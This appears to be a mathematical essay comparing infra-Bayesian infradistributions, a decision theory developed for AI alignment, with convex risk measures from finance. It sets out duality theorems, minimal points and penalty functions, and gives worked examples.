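# Infra-Bayesian results and their earlier counterparts in convex analysis and mathematical finance

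## What are infradistributions and convex risk measures?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, have developed since 2020 for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Its central object, the infradistribution, replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of weighted distributions and values each option by the worst of them. Convex risk measures come from mathematical finance, where banks and regulators use them to determine how much capital a risky position needs. They also take a worst case over many distributions. The two theories developed separately and share almost no vocabulary, but their axioms differ essentially only in how they treat sure amounts of money.

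### The problem behind each theory

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for such a learner assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the list. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that an AI system acting in the real world cannot meet this assumption. The world contains the system itself, and perhaps more complex systems, so no hypothesis simple enough for the system to compute describes the world completely. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong when the assumption fails.

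Kosoy and Appel address this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Suppose that every second bit in a stream is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complicated to compute. No hypothesis on the learner's list describes the whole stream, but the learner can still adopt the hypothesis "every second bit is 0", which is the set of all probability distributions with that property. The learner doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nothing justifies a choice of probabilities. The learner ranks each policy by its expected payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined adversary who picks this distribution Murphy. If the true environment lies in the set, a policy's expected payoff is at least its worst-case value.

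In finance, the theory began with problems in Value at Risk, the industry's standard risk measure. It counts a position as acceptable when the probability of a loss stays below a chosen level, say 5%. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, explain that this ignores the size of rare losses and can penalise diversification. For example, two positions that each lose 1 in a different 4% of cases are acceptable separately, but held together they lose money in 8% of cases and are not. Value at Risk also relies on a single probability model, estimated from past data. According to Föllmer and Weber, this reliance became apparent as a defect during the financial crisis, about a decade after the first axioms. Avoiding it was therefore not the theory's main founding motive, though the mathematics made it possible early on and the crisis made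 it urgent. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, already count robustness against model uncertainty among the most appealing properties of convex risk measures.

### Worst-case value: the chance of rain

A payoff function f gives the payoff in each possible outcome. It is called a position in finance and an act in decision theory. A functional h assigns each payoff function a single number, its value. The familiar case is expected value under a known probability distribution.

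Suppose a forecaster will commit only to a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.3 in the worst case. A bet that pays 1 if it stays dry does worst when the chance of rain is 0.6, so it is worth 0.4. The two values add up to 0.7, although anyone who holds both bets receives 1 whatever the weather, and the worst-case value of the pair is indeed 1. Hedging has removed the uncertainty. Halves of the two bets together make a sure 0.5, while the average of the two separate values is only 0.35. This is concavity: a functional is concave if the value of a mixture is never below the mixture of the values, or

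h(pf + (1−p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(f′) for p between 0 and 1.

Under a single probability distribution the two sides are always equal.

The forecaster's range is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents an uncertain belief. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of them. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Levi named these sets and Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes this valuation as a zero-sum game in which an agent picks an action and an adversary picks the outcome distribution from that action's credal set.

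### What λ and b add

A credal set is enough for one decision, but Diffractor and Vanessa found it insufficient for an agent that observes something and then decides again. In their example, an agent sees how a fair coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, called REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin landed tails. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

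When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and doesn't lower its reward in REVERSE HEADS. Before the toss, the agent prefers to say "tails" on heads too. Always saying "tails" earns an expected 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up earns 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is only 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and then considers only what can still happen, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst cases are now equal, so the agent no longer prefers "tails".

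The agent can fix this by tracking two numbers for each environment, the probability of having reached this point and the expected payoff from the branch that did not happen. The probability here is 0.5, and the expected payoff is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "tails" is worth 0.5·0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5·1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent now ranks the two answers the same way after the toss as before it.

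These two numbers are λ and b. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and neither λ nor b is negative. It values a payoff function at

λ·E_μ[f] + b.

Here λ scales the part of the payoff that depends on the outcome, and b is an amount received whatever the outcome. One can also write the pair as (m, b), where m = λμ is a measure, meaning that it gives each outcome a non-negative weight and the weights need not sum to 1. Then m(f) is the weighted sum of the payoffs.

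In its set form, an infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that meets two main further conditions. The first is upper completeness, which means the set contains every point that could be added without lowering any worst-case value. This makes the description unique, because two different sets of this kind always give different worst-case values for some payoff function. The second is normalisation, which gives a certain payoff of 0 the value 0 and a certain payoff of 1 the value 1. In terms of the pairs, this means that the minimum of b over the set is 0 and the minimum of λ + b is 1.

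In its functional form, an infradistribution is a rule h that is monotone (if one payoff function pays at least as much as another in every outcome, its value is at least as high), concave and suitably continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The value h(f) is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the set, and a duality theorem lets us recover the set from h. An ordinary probability distribution is the case in which h is linear. A credal set is the case in which the worst case always has λ = 1 and b = 0.

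### Two versions of the definition

Kosoy and Appel published two versions of this definition, and the differences matter for any comparison. In the first technical post, from August 2020, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as a finite set, the unit interval or the space of infinite bit strings. The follow-up post allows any bounded continuous payoff function, including those with negative values, and any Polish space of outcomes. Polish spaces include all compact metric spaces, as well as the natural numbers and the real line.

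The change alters which points upper completion may add. For example, a pair might put a weight of −0.2 on rain and have b = 0.2. Its value on f is 0.2 − 0.2·f(rain), which cannot fall below 0 while payoffs stay between 0 and 1, so adding this pair to a member of the set never lowers a worst case. Such a pair is an sa-measure, meaning that m may have a negative part as long as m(f) + b is never negative for payoffs between 0 and 1. The first version adds all sa-measures and then requires the minimal points, those that upper completion could not have added, to be a-measures. But if a bet on rain can pay 10, the same pair is worth −1.8. When payoffs can have any size and sign, the only addition that never lowers a worst case is an increase in b, so the second version adds nothing else and does not need signed measures.

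The continuity conditions also change. The first version requires h to be uniformly continuous. The second requires h to be Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in any payoff. It also requires h to have compact almost-support, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that changing payoffs only outside it, by at most d, changes the value by at most ε·d. Any single probability distribution on a Polish space has compact almost-support. Appel changed the conditions because several ways of combining infradistributions, and of measuring the distance between them, behaved badly in the first version.

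Setting h(1) = 1 is a natural way to fix the scale when 1 is the best possible payoff. This choice becomes more arbitrary once payoffs have no upper limit, as the follow-up post acknowledges, because nothing then singles out 1. The finance literature fixes the value of every guaranteed amount, not only 1.

### Coherent and convex risk measures

A supervisor first decides which positions are acceptable, on the understanding that whatever pays at least as much as an acceptable position in every outcome is acceptable too. The risk ρ(f) is the smallest sum that, added to f, makes it acceptable. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, set out the axioms:

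- Monotonicity: if f pays at least as much as f′ in every outcome, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(f′).
- Cash-additivity, which they call cash-invariance: ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for every constant c. Five more in cash means five less in required capital.
- Convexity: ρ(pf + (1−p)f′) ≤ p·ρ(f) + (1−p)·ρ(f′), so that diversification never costs extra capital.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(af) = a·ρ(f) for every a ≥ 0.

A functional that satisfies the first three axioms is a convex risk measure, and one that also satisfies the fourth is coherent. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath introduced coherent risk measures in 1999. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) and, independently, *Putting order in risk measures* (Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, 2002) extended the theory to convex risk measures. Föllmer and Weber also credit a 2000 paper by Heath. The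 fourth axiom is hard to defend in practice because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large.

No probability appears in these axioms. Probabilities enter through a representation that holds under mild continuity conditions:

ρ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−f] − α(Q) }.

Here Q ranges over probability distributions, and the function α assigns a penalty to each. The larger the penalty, the less seriously the supervisor takes that model. For a coherent measure, the minimal penalty function is 0 on some set of distributions and infinite elsewhere, so the measure is the worst-case expected loss over a credal set.

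A model with a finite charge can affect the value of a large bet without affecting a small one. In the rain example, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 still carries no charge, but we add an outlying model that puts the chance of rain at 0.1 and carries a charge of 0.25. For a bet that pays 1 on rain, the outlier gives 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. This is above the 0.3 from the original range, so the outlier has no effect. For a bet that pays 10, the original range gives 3 and the outlier gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the outlier determines the value, and the bet is worth only about four times as much as the first despite paying ten times as much.

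### One sign convention and four grades of match

That calculation has already turned the signs round. Finance measures the need for capital and infra-Bayesianism measures value, so the convention from here on is ρ = −h, with h always on the utility side. The original bet on rain has h = 0.3 and ρ = −0.3: its holder could withdraw 0.3 and still have an acceptable position. Convexity of ρ becomes concavity of h, and the representation becomes

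h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) }.

Writers in finance have made the same switch. *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2007) uses "risk-adjusted values", the negatives of risk measures, because they simplify calculations over several periods. Economists derived the same formulas from axioms about preferences, after applying a utility function to the payoffs. Föllmer and Knispel attribute the version without charges to Gilboa and Schmeidler in the late 1980s and the version with charges to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini.

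The term E_Q[f] + α(Q) is the value that an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = α(Q) gives to f. So α(Q) is the counterpart of b in finance, but finance has no counterpart for a λ other than 1.

| Condition | Infradistribution h | Convex risk measure, as h = −ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes |
| Concave | yes | yes |
| h(0) = 0 | yes | a common extra requirement |
| Sure amounts | only h(1) = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every c |
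| Continuity | a separate axiom | Lipschitz, as a consequence of the axioms |

The last row follows from the one above it. If two payoff functions f and f′ never differ by more than d, then f ≤ f′ + d, so monotonicity and cash-additivity give h(f) ≤ h(f′) + d. Without cash-additivity this argument fails, and Kosoy and Appel have to impose continuity separately.

An infradistribution can be far from cash-additive. For example, let h(f) be the smaller of 2·E_μ[f] and 1. This h satisfies every infra-Bayesian condition, yet it values a sure 0.25 at 0.5 and a sure 3 at 1. No supervisor could read these values as amounts of capital. They are less strange as a description of preferences, because cash-additivity, as Acciaio and Penner remark, is the only one of their axioms that does not come from classical utility theory.

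Comparing theorems, as opposed to definitions, takes a finer scale, and four grades will do:

- Same theorem: after translation, the assumptions and the conclusion agree, apart from technical choices such as the space of outcomes.
- Special case: an earlier theorem contains the infra-Bayesian one and covers more.
- Generalisation: the infra-Bayesian theorem contains the earlier one and covers more, for instance by allowing any λ where finance has only λ = 1.
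- No counterpart found: a search of the older literature turned up nothing that matches.

The fourth grade is weaker than a finding of novelty, because neighbouring fields often have the same object under another name. For example, Föllmer and Knispel point out that the axioms of coherent risk measures in finance also appear in Huber's work on robust statistics, under the name "upper expectations", and that Huber proved the worst-case representation there for finitely many scenarios.

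## Is the duality theorem for infradistributions the Fenchel–Moreau theorem?

The duality theorem for infradistributions, which lets one pass between the functional h and the set of a-measures, is largely the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, the basic duality result of convex analysis. The rest is a few short standard arguments. A 2015 theorem that doesn't assume cash-additivity already covers the passage from h to measures on Polish spaces. On non-compact spaces, however, Kosoy and Appel's continuity condition is stricter than the ones in finance, and it excludes a well-known convex risk measure.

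### Lines below a convex graph

Take a convex function F and a straight line of slope m below its graph. Write the line as m(x) − c. It stays below the graph as long as c is at least the largest value of m(x) − F(x), and this largest value is the conjugate of F at m:

F\*(m) = sup over x of { m(x) − F(x) }.

So m(x) − F\*(m) is the highest line of slope m that fits under the graph. The highest value that any of these lines reaches at x is the double conjugate, F\*\*(x) = sup over m of { m(x) − F\*(m) }. Since none of these lines rises above F, F\*\*(x) ≤ F(x) for every x, whether or not F is convex. *Convex Optimization Notes*, lecture notes with proofs in the proof checker Lean, treats this inequality separately as weak duality.

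The Fenchel–Moreau theorem gives equality: F\*\* = F if F is convex, proper and closed. Proper means that F is finite somewhere and never −∞. Closed means that the region on and above the graph contains all its limit points. Under these assumptions that region is a closed convex set, and the Hahn–Banach theorem puts a hyperplane between such a set and any point outside it. A point just under the graph therefore has a hyperplane passing above it and below the graph, so the lines come as close to the graph as one likes. (The hyperplane might be vertical and have no slope, but properness allows one to tilt it slightly.)

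All of this still holds when x is a payoff function instead of a number. In that case m is a continuous linear functional, which assigns a number to each payoff function linearly. Convex analysts had the infinite-dimensional theory by the 1960s. Rockafellar drew on Moreau's recent work to extend a companion theorem of Fenchel's to spaces of any dimension, in a paper his journal received in September 1964.

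For a concave h on the utility side the picture turns upside down, with lines above the graph:

β(m) = sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) },

h(f) = inf over m of { m(f) + β(m) }.

### What Kosoy and Appel prove

Their first technical post states the duality as two theorems. Theorem 4 starts from an infradistribution in set form and shows that its worst-case value h meets the conditions of the functional form. The theorem sets h to −∞ for payoff functions that leave the range from 0 to 1. Theorem 5 goes the other way. Any h that meets the conditions comes from the set of all pairs (m, b) with

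b ≥ sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) },

and going from set to functional and back, or the reverse, returns exactly what one started with. Both theorems also have a Lipschitz version, which corresponds to an upper bound on λ at the minimal points. Theorem 1 of the follow-up post proves the same equivalence for bounded continuous payoffs on Polish spaces.

The right-hand side of the recovery formula is β(m), so an infradistribution in set form is the region on and above the graph of a conjugate function. Kosoy and Appel call the result Legendre–Fenchel duality, and their proof invokes the Fenchel–Moreau theorem by name to recover h.

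### From h to a-measures, step by step

The derivation is shortest when payoffs may have any size and the space X of outcomes is compact.

The first step is to express h through its concave conjugate. By the Riesz representation theorem, the continuous linear functionals on the continuous payoff functions are exactly the finite signed measures. Since h is concave and continuous, the Fenchel–Moreau theorem implies that h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a finite signed measure and b is a constant. At this stage m may have a negative part and b may have either sign.

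Because h is monotone, no pair (m, b) in the set has an m with a negative part. Suppose that m(f) = −0.1 for some payoff function f ≥ 0. For t > 0, the pair assigns tf the value b − 0.1t, which is below 0 when t is large enough. But monotonicity gives h(tf) ≥ h(0) = 0, and every pair in the set must assign tf a value of at least h(tf), so this pair is not in the set.

Each pair assigns the value b to the constant payoff 0 and λ + b to the constant payoff 1, so the normalisations require the infimum of b over all pairs to be 0 and the infimum of λ + b to be 1.

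If h has Lipschitz constant L, every weight λ is at most L. A sure loss of c has value h(−c) ≥ −Lc, so every pair must satisfy b − λc ≥ −Lc. Dividing by c and letting c → ∞ gives λ ≤ L.

| Condition on h | Consequence for the pairs (m, b) | Source of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Concave and closed | signed measures with constants recover h exactly | Fenchel–Moreau |
| Monotone | m has no negative part | extra: scale the payoff up |
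| h(0) = 0 | infimum of b is 0 | extra: insert f = 0 |
| h(1) = 1 | infimum of λ + b is 1 | extra: insert f = 1 |
| Lipschitz with constant L | λ ≤ L | extra: insert large losses |
| h(c) = c for every c | λ = 1 | finance only |

The last row gives Föllmer and Schied's 2002 representation of convex risk measures. If h(c) = c for every constant c, then λc + b ≥ c for every c. This forces λ = 1, because a smaller λ violates the inequality when c is a large enough gain, and a larger λ violates it when c is a large enough loss.

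Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, derives the finance theorem by the same route. His risk functionals are convex, monotone and closed (lower semicontinuous), and they assign each constant its own value. He shows that their conjugates are exactly the closed convex penalty functions that are finite only on probability densities and have infimum 0. He calls this a routine exercise in conjugate duality and says that researchers in finance did not know the background. So the alignment researchers were not the first to reach this theorem from outside convex analysis.

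Unlike Kosoy and Appel, Rockafellar fixes a reference probability P₀ and considers only distributions with a density with respect to it, so an event with probability 0 under P₀ has probability 0 under every model. This excludes their standard example, "every second bit is 0", whose credal set contains a point mass for each of uncountably many bit strings. No single P₀ can give all of those strings positive probability. Kosoy and Appel's theorem needs continuous payoff functions and measures without a reference probability.

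### Why payoffs between 0 and 1 are harder

In the first technical post the scaling argument fails, because tf soon leaves the permitted range. Signed measures are therefore not ruled out, and the proof has to show that each one is unnecessary. Suppose that a pair has weight −0.2 on rain, weight 0.8 on dry weather and b = 0.5. It can be replaced with a pair that has weight 0 on rain, 0.8 on dry weather and b = 0.3. For payoffs up to 1, the new pair never gives a higher value than the old one. The new pair, like the old one, also never falls below h, because raising the payoff on rain to 1 cannot lower h, by monotonicity, and the old pair's value for the raised payoff is 0.3 + 0.8·f(dry), which is the new pair's value for the original f.

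The bound on λ is harder still in this setting, and Kosoy and Appel prove it with a separation argument involving three convex sets. Their outline of the proof describes these two parts as nightmares. Both become short if one extends h beyond the interval differently. Kosoy and Appel set h to −∞ as soon as a payoff exceeds 1, and this breaks monotonicity at the upper edge. One can instead cap the payoff at 1 and use h(min(f, 1)) for every non-negative f. The extended functional is still concave and monotone, so the scaling argument works again and no signed measures appear. For the bound on λ, use

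h_L(f) = sup over g between 0 and 1 of { h(g) − L·‖f − g‖ },

where ‖f − g‖ is the largest difference between the two payoff functions. This functional is concave, has Lipschitz constant L everywhere and agrees with h on the original range. Fenchel–Moreau applied to it needs only measures of total weight at most L.

In the discussion under the post, Appel defended signed measures, arguing in part that the duality would be less tidy without them. The capped extension shows that the duality still holds without signed measures. He has a stronger case on upper completion, which is a single addition of sets when signed measures are available but requires a clumsier rule otherwise.

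### A worst case that no pair attains: h(t) = √t

The case of a single outcome is enough to show how much continuity the theorem needs. A payoff function is then a number t between 0 and 1, a measure is a weight λ, and a pair (λ, b) defines the line λt + b.

Let h(t) = √t on [0, 1], which is concave and increasing, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The smallest b that keeps the line λt + b on or above the curve is the maximum of √t − λt. For λ ≥ 1/2, the maximum is at t = 1/(4λ²), so b = 1/(4λ). The line of slope 1 has b = 0.25 and touches the curve at t = 0.25. The line of slope 50 has b = 0.005 and touches it at t = 0.0001. Lines with slope less than 1/2 are redundant, because they meet the curve only at t = 1 and lie above the line of slope 1/2 everywhere else.

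At t = 0 each line has the value 1/(4λ). These values approach 0 as λ grows, but no line reaches 0. Fenchel–Moreau still holds, since it gives the value only as an infimum, which need not be attained. But Murphy has no worst pair to choose at t = 0, because √t becomes infinitely steep there and so is not Lipschitz.

The square root is uniformly continuous, so it counts as an infradistribution in the first technical post, although not as a bounded one. The duality formula can fail for a function with a jump. Let h(0) = 0 and h(t) = 1 for every t above 0. This h is also concave and increasing, but it is not closed. Every line above it has intercept b ≥ 1, so the duality formula gives 1 at t = 0 instead of 0.

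Cash-additivity rules out both examples. With one outcome it leaves only h(t) = t. With more outcomes it fixes λ = 1, so no sequence of ever-steeper pairs can form. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2017), in *Duality formulas for robust pricing and hedging in discrete time*, prove a corresponding result for hedging. They study the largest amount that a trader can subtract from a claim and still reach an acceptable position by trading. If the possible price paths form a compact set and the market offers no trade that is too good to be true, this amount equals a minimum of E_Q[f] + α(Q), and some distribution attains it. An upper bound on λ does the same job as λ = 1 here, and this is what the Lipschitz condition supplies. (Finance also has a class with λ ≤ 1, the cash-subadditive measures.)

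Continuity itself need not be a separate assumption in the follow-up post's setting. According to *Provisions and Economic Capital for Credit Losses* (2024), Ruszczyński and Shapiro proved in *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2006) that a proper, monotone, convex functional on a Banach lattice is continuous in the interior of its domain. A Banach lattice is a complete normed space with a compatible ordering, and the bounded continuous payoff functions form one. The classical Namioka–Klee theorem says that positive linear functionals on such a space are always continuous. Related work includes a 2009 article by Biagini and Frittelli, cited in *On the Lebesgue Property of Monotone Convex Functions* (2013), on extending this theorem.

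In the follow-up post, h is finite for every bounded payoff, so no payoff function lies on the edge of the domain and Ruszczyński and Shapiro's theorem applies everywhere. The Lipschitz axiom adds a common bound on the slopes. For example, with one outcome, h(t) = (1 − e^(−t))/(1 − e^(−1)) is concave, increasing and correctly normalised on the whole real line. It has a supporting line at every point, but the slopes of these lines grow without bound as losses grow. In the first technical post, the payoff functions 0 and 1 lie on the edge of the domain, and even continuity there requires a separate assumption.

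### Keeping the measures countably additive

An ordinary measure is countably additive, meaning that the weight of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. On a compact space, every continuous linear functional comes from such a measure, but this is false on the natural numbers. Kosoy and Appel's written proof therefore has a gap, because they assume that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions comes from a finite signed measure for any Polish space, including the natural numbers.

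*Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2015) gives an example of an expectation that is linear, monotone, Lipschitz and cash-additive but does not come from any countably additive measure. The payoff f(n) = 1 − 1/n approaches 1 without reaching it, yet some finitely additive probability gives it an expectation of exactly 1. Such a probability must assign 0 to every finite set {1, …, n}, since any weight there would pull the expectation below 1. If it were countably additive, it would then assign 0 to the whole space, but it assigns 1.

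Kosoy and Appel knew about finitely additive measures. One reason they gave for excluding discontinuous payoff functions was that allowing them would introduce such measures. But every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so these measures can arise there even when only continuous payoff functions are allowed.

The compact almost-support condition rules out the finitely additive example. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set such that changing a payoff only outside that set changes its value by at most ε times the size of the change. The example violates this because compact sets of natural numbers are finite, and it gives the value 1 to a payoff that is 0 on a finite set and 1 elsewhere, whichever finite set is chosen.

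The condition also closes the gap in general. Let f lie between 0 and 1 and vanish on the compact set for ε. Then h(−tf) ≥ −εt for every t > 0, so any pair (m, b) in the set must satisfy b − t·m(f) ≥ −εt, and letting t grow gives m(f) ≤ ε. Every m in the set therefore has almost all its weight on one common compact set, which probabilists call tightness. A tight functional is countably additive, because continuous payoffs that decrease pointwise to 0 do so uniformly on the compact set, and their values outside it contribute at most a multiple of ε. Kosoy and Appel use the first half of this argument later in the same proof, for a different purpose. The theorem is correct, and repairing its proof takes only a few lines.

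Cheridito and colleagues work with the convex mirror image φ(f) = −h(−f) and require no cash-additivity, so their dual variables are finite measures of any total weight. Two of their conditions translate as follows:

- Continuity from below: if payoff functions rise pointwise to f, their values rise to h(f). This guarantees that some countably additive measure attains the worst case.
- Continuity from above: if payoff functions fall pointwise to f, their values fall to h(f). This is weaker, and any representation by countably additive measures implies it, even one without a worst member.

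Let h(f) be the infimum of f(n) over all natural numbers n, which represents complete ignorance about n. This functional is continuous from above but not from below. A payoff of 1 on the first k numbers and 0 afterwards has worst-case value 0 for every k, but as k grows these payoffs increase to the constant 1, which has value 1. The payoff 1/n also has worst-case value 0, and no countably additive probability attains it, because the expectation of 1/n is always positive. Compact almost-support also excludes this belief. Kosoy and Appel describe that condition as ruling out too much Knightian uncertainty, which is exactly what it does here.

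Together with the Lipschitz condition, compact almost-support implies continuity from below, again because monotone convergence of continuous functions to a continuous limit is uniform on compact sets. So the result of Cheridito and colleagues applies to every infradistribution on a Polish space. It represents h by countably additive measures and constants, with the minimum attained, and it predates the first infra-Bayesian post by five years. It also covers functionals that are not Lipschitz, that take infinite values, or that act on unbounded payoffs. Cheridito and colleagues point out that if cash-additivity is added, only probability measures remain.

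The implication doesn't run backwards. Rockafellar lists the log-exponential functional among his examples, which on the utility side is

h(f) = −log E_μ[e^(−f)].

Its penalty is the relative entropy of Q with respect to μ, a standard measure of how far Q departs from μ. In finance, ρ = −h is called the entropic risk measure. Let μ give the number n probability 2^(−n), so that the numbers above ten have total probability 1/1024. A loss of 1 on all the numbers above ten lowers the value by about 0.0017, but a loss of 100 on them lowers it by about 93, or 0.93 per unit of loss. For any finite set, the reduction per unit tends to 1 as the loss on all numbers outside the set grows. No finite set therefore passes the test for ε = 0.5, so the entropic risk measure on the natural numbers is not an infradistribution.

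The tightness condition that Cheridito and colleagues use allows a larger compact set for a larger stake, whereas Kosoy and Appel require one compact set that works for every stake. This makes no difference for credal sets, because a stake ten times as large has ten times the effect. It does make a difference with penalties, as in the rain example, where the outlying model mattered only for the larger bet.

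The grade therefore depends on which earlier theorem is used for comparison. The infra-Bayesian theorem is a special case of general convex duality. It generalises the finance theorem when outcomes form a compact space, because every convex risk measure on continuous payoffs with h(0) = 0 is then an infradistribution, and infradistributions also allow other values of λ. On the natural numbers, neither class contains the other.

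### Did the novelty begin after Theorem 3?

In the first technical post, Kosoy and Appel write that Theorems 1, 2 and 3 are elementary and that someone has probably proved them in greater generality in convex analysis. They describe what follows as more novel.

They are right about the three theorems. Theorem 1 says that every continuous linear functional that is non-negative on all sa-measures has the form c·(m(f) + b), where c ≥ 0 and f is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1. In convex analysis, proving this means computing a dual cone, which takes a few lines. A continuous linear functional on pairs (m, b) has the form m(g) + cb for some continuous function g and number c. Its value at a unit weight on the outcome x with b = 0 is g(x), so g(x) ≥ 0. Its value at a weight of −1 on x with b = 1 is c − g(x), so g(x) ≤ c. If c > 0, dividing g by c gives f, and if c = 0, the functional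 is 0.

By Theorem 2, every point of a closed set of sa-measures lies above a minimal one. The proof combines compactness with Zorn's lemma, and results of this type are called the domination property in vector optimisation. By Theorem 3, if two closed convex sets have different minimal points, some payoff function has different worst-case values over them. This is another application of Hahn–Banach separation, which also shows that a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces containing it.

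But the line comes two theorems too early, because Theorems 4 and 5, which directly follow it in the post, are the Fenchel–Moreau theorem with monotonicity and normalisation added. Using the pairs to represent functionals is not new either. Any monotone concave functional without cash-additivity produces measures whose weights need not sum to 1, each with its own constant, and in the 2015 theorem of Cheridito and colleagues the constant is the conjugate φ\*. Kosoy and Appel claim, more specifically, that nobody had used such pairs to make an agent's choices after an observation agree with its earlier plans. Duality theory has no bearing on that claim, since it describes a functional at a single moment and does not involve observations.

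## Are minimal points the same as a minimal penalty function?

When payoffs can have any size, the minimal points of an infradistribution, as the follow-up post defines them, form the graph of finance's minimal penalty function, extended to measures whose total weight is not 1. The minimal points are only part of that graph if payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, as in the first technical post. Kosoy and Appel also use the values of λ and b at the minimal points to define several classes of infradistributions, most of which had names in finance, economics or statistics well before 2020.

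### Many sets with the same worst-case values

Someone who writes down a belief starts with a set, but many sets give the same h, and the duality theorem recovers only one of them. The forecaster who commits to a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 could list two distributions, one for each end of the range. The expected payoff of any bet changes linearly with the chance of rain, so its lowest value over the range is at one of the ends. The two distributions therefore give the same value for every bet as the full range does. Adding a pair with a 0.45 chance of rain and b = 0.1 doesn't change these values either, because the pair's value is always 0.1 above that of a distribution already in the range.

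Kosoy and Appel turn such a list into the largest set with the same values by taking its closure, adding all mixtures of its points and then applying upper completion. Like the last step, the first two leave the values unchanged, because a limit or mixture of points cannot have a value below the infimum over those points. Proposition 2 of the first technical post shows that no larger set has the same values. If a pair lies outside the upper completion of a closed convex set, some payoff function gives it a value below the worst case over that set, so adding it would change h.

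A point is minimal if subtracting any nonzero sa-measure from it takes us out of the set. By Proposition 3, which follows from Theorem 2, Murphy does just as well by choosing only among minimal points, because the minimal point below a pair has a value at least as low for every payoff function. By Proposition 4, upper completion leaves the minimal points unchanged, and the upper completion of the minimal points alone is the whole set. Together with Theorem 3, this means that the minimal points identify the belief.

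Not every minimal point is needed, though. Every chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 gives a minimal point with λ = 1 and b = 0, but Murphy can always achieve the worst case by choosing either 0.3 or 0.6.

### The lowest b for a given measure

In the follow-up post, where upper completion may only increase b, we can find the minimal point below a pair simply by keeping m fixed and lowering b as far as possible without leaving the set. By the recovery formula, the lowest b is the conjugate β(m), the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all payoff functions f.

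A convex risk measure can have many penalty functions, and finance picks out the smallest. Acciaio and Penner give this formula for it:

α_min(Q) = sup over f of { E_Q[−f] − ρ(f) }.

Substituting ρ = −h turns the right-hand side into

sup over f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] },

which is β at m = Q. So the lowest b for a probability distribution and its minimal penalty are the same number, and the two fields compute it with the same formula.

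No penalty function smaller than α_min represents h. If a function α represents h, then h(f) ≤ E_Q[f] + α(Q) for every f and Q, so α(Q) is at least h(f) − E_Q[f] for every f, and hence at least α_min(Q). A smaller penalty function has a larger region on and above its graph, so choosing the smallest penalty, as in finance, amounts to choosing the largest set, as Kosoy and Appel do.

The same inequality guarantees an agent an expected payoff of at least h(f) − α_min(Q) from f if the true distribution is Q. A credal set gives a guarantee only for distributions inside it, whereas a penalty function gives one that weakens gradually as the penalty rises. Kosoy makes a similar point in reply to a reader who asked what fact about the world determines an agent's a-measures. She describes infradistributions that are not crisp as fuzzy properties of the true distribution. Her reply explains what a given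 penalty guarantees, but not how large the penalty should be.

### The entropic example

The entropic risk measure makes these quantities easy to compute. Acciaio and Penner derive it from exponential utility. A position f is acceptable if E_μ[1 − e^(−γf)] ≥ 0, where the number γ > 0 measures aversion to risk. The largest sum that its holder can withdraw while keeping it acceptable is

h(f) = −(1/γ)·log E_μ[e^(−γf)].

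Take γ = 1 and two equally likely states in which f pays 0 and 1. Then h(f) = −log((1 + e^(−1))/2), or about 0.380, which is below the expected payoff of 0.5. To find the distribution that Murphy picks, multiply each state's probability by e^(−f) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. This gives about (0.731, 0.269), with the larger weight on the state that pays nothing. The expected payoff under this distribution is 0.269, so the penalty makes up the remaining 0.111. This agrees with the relative entropy:

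0.731·log(0.731/0.5) + 0.269·log(0.269/0.5) ≈ 0.111.

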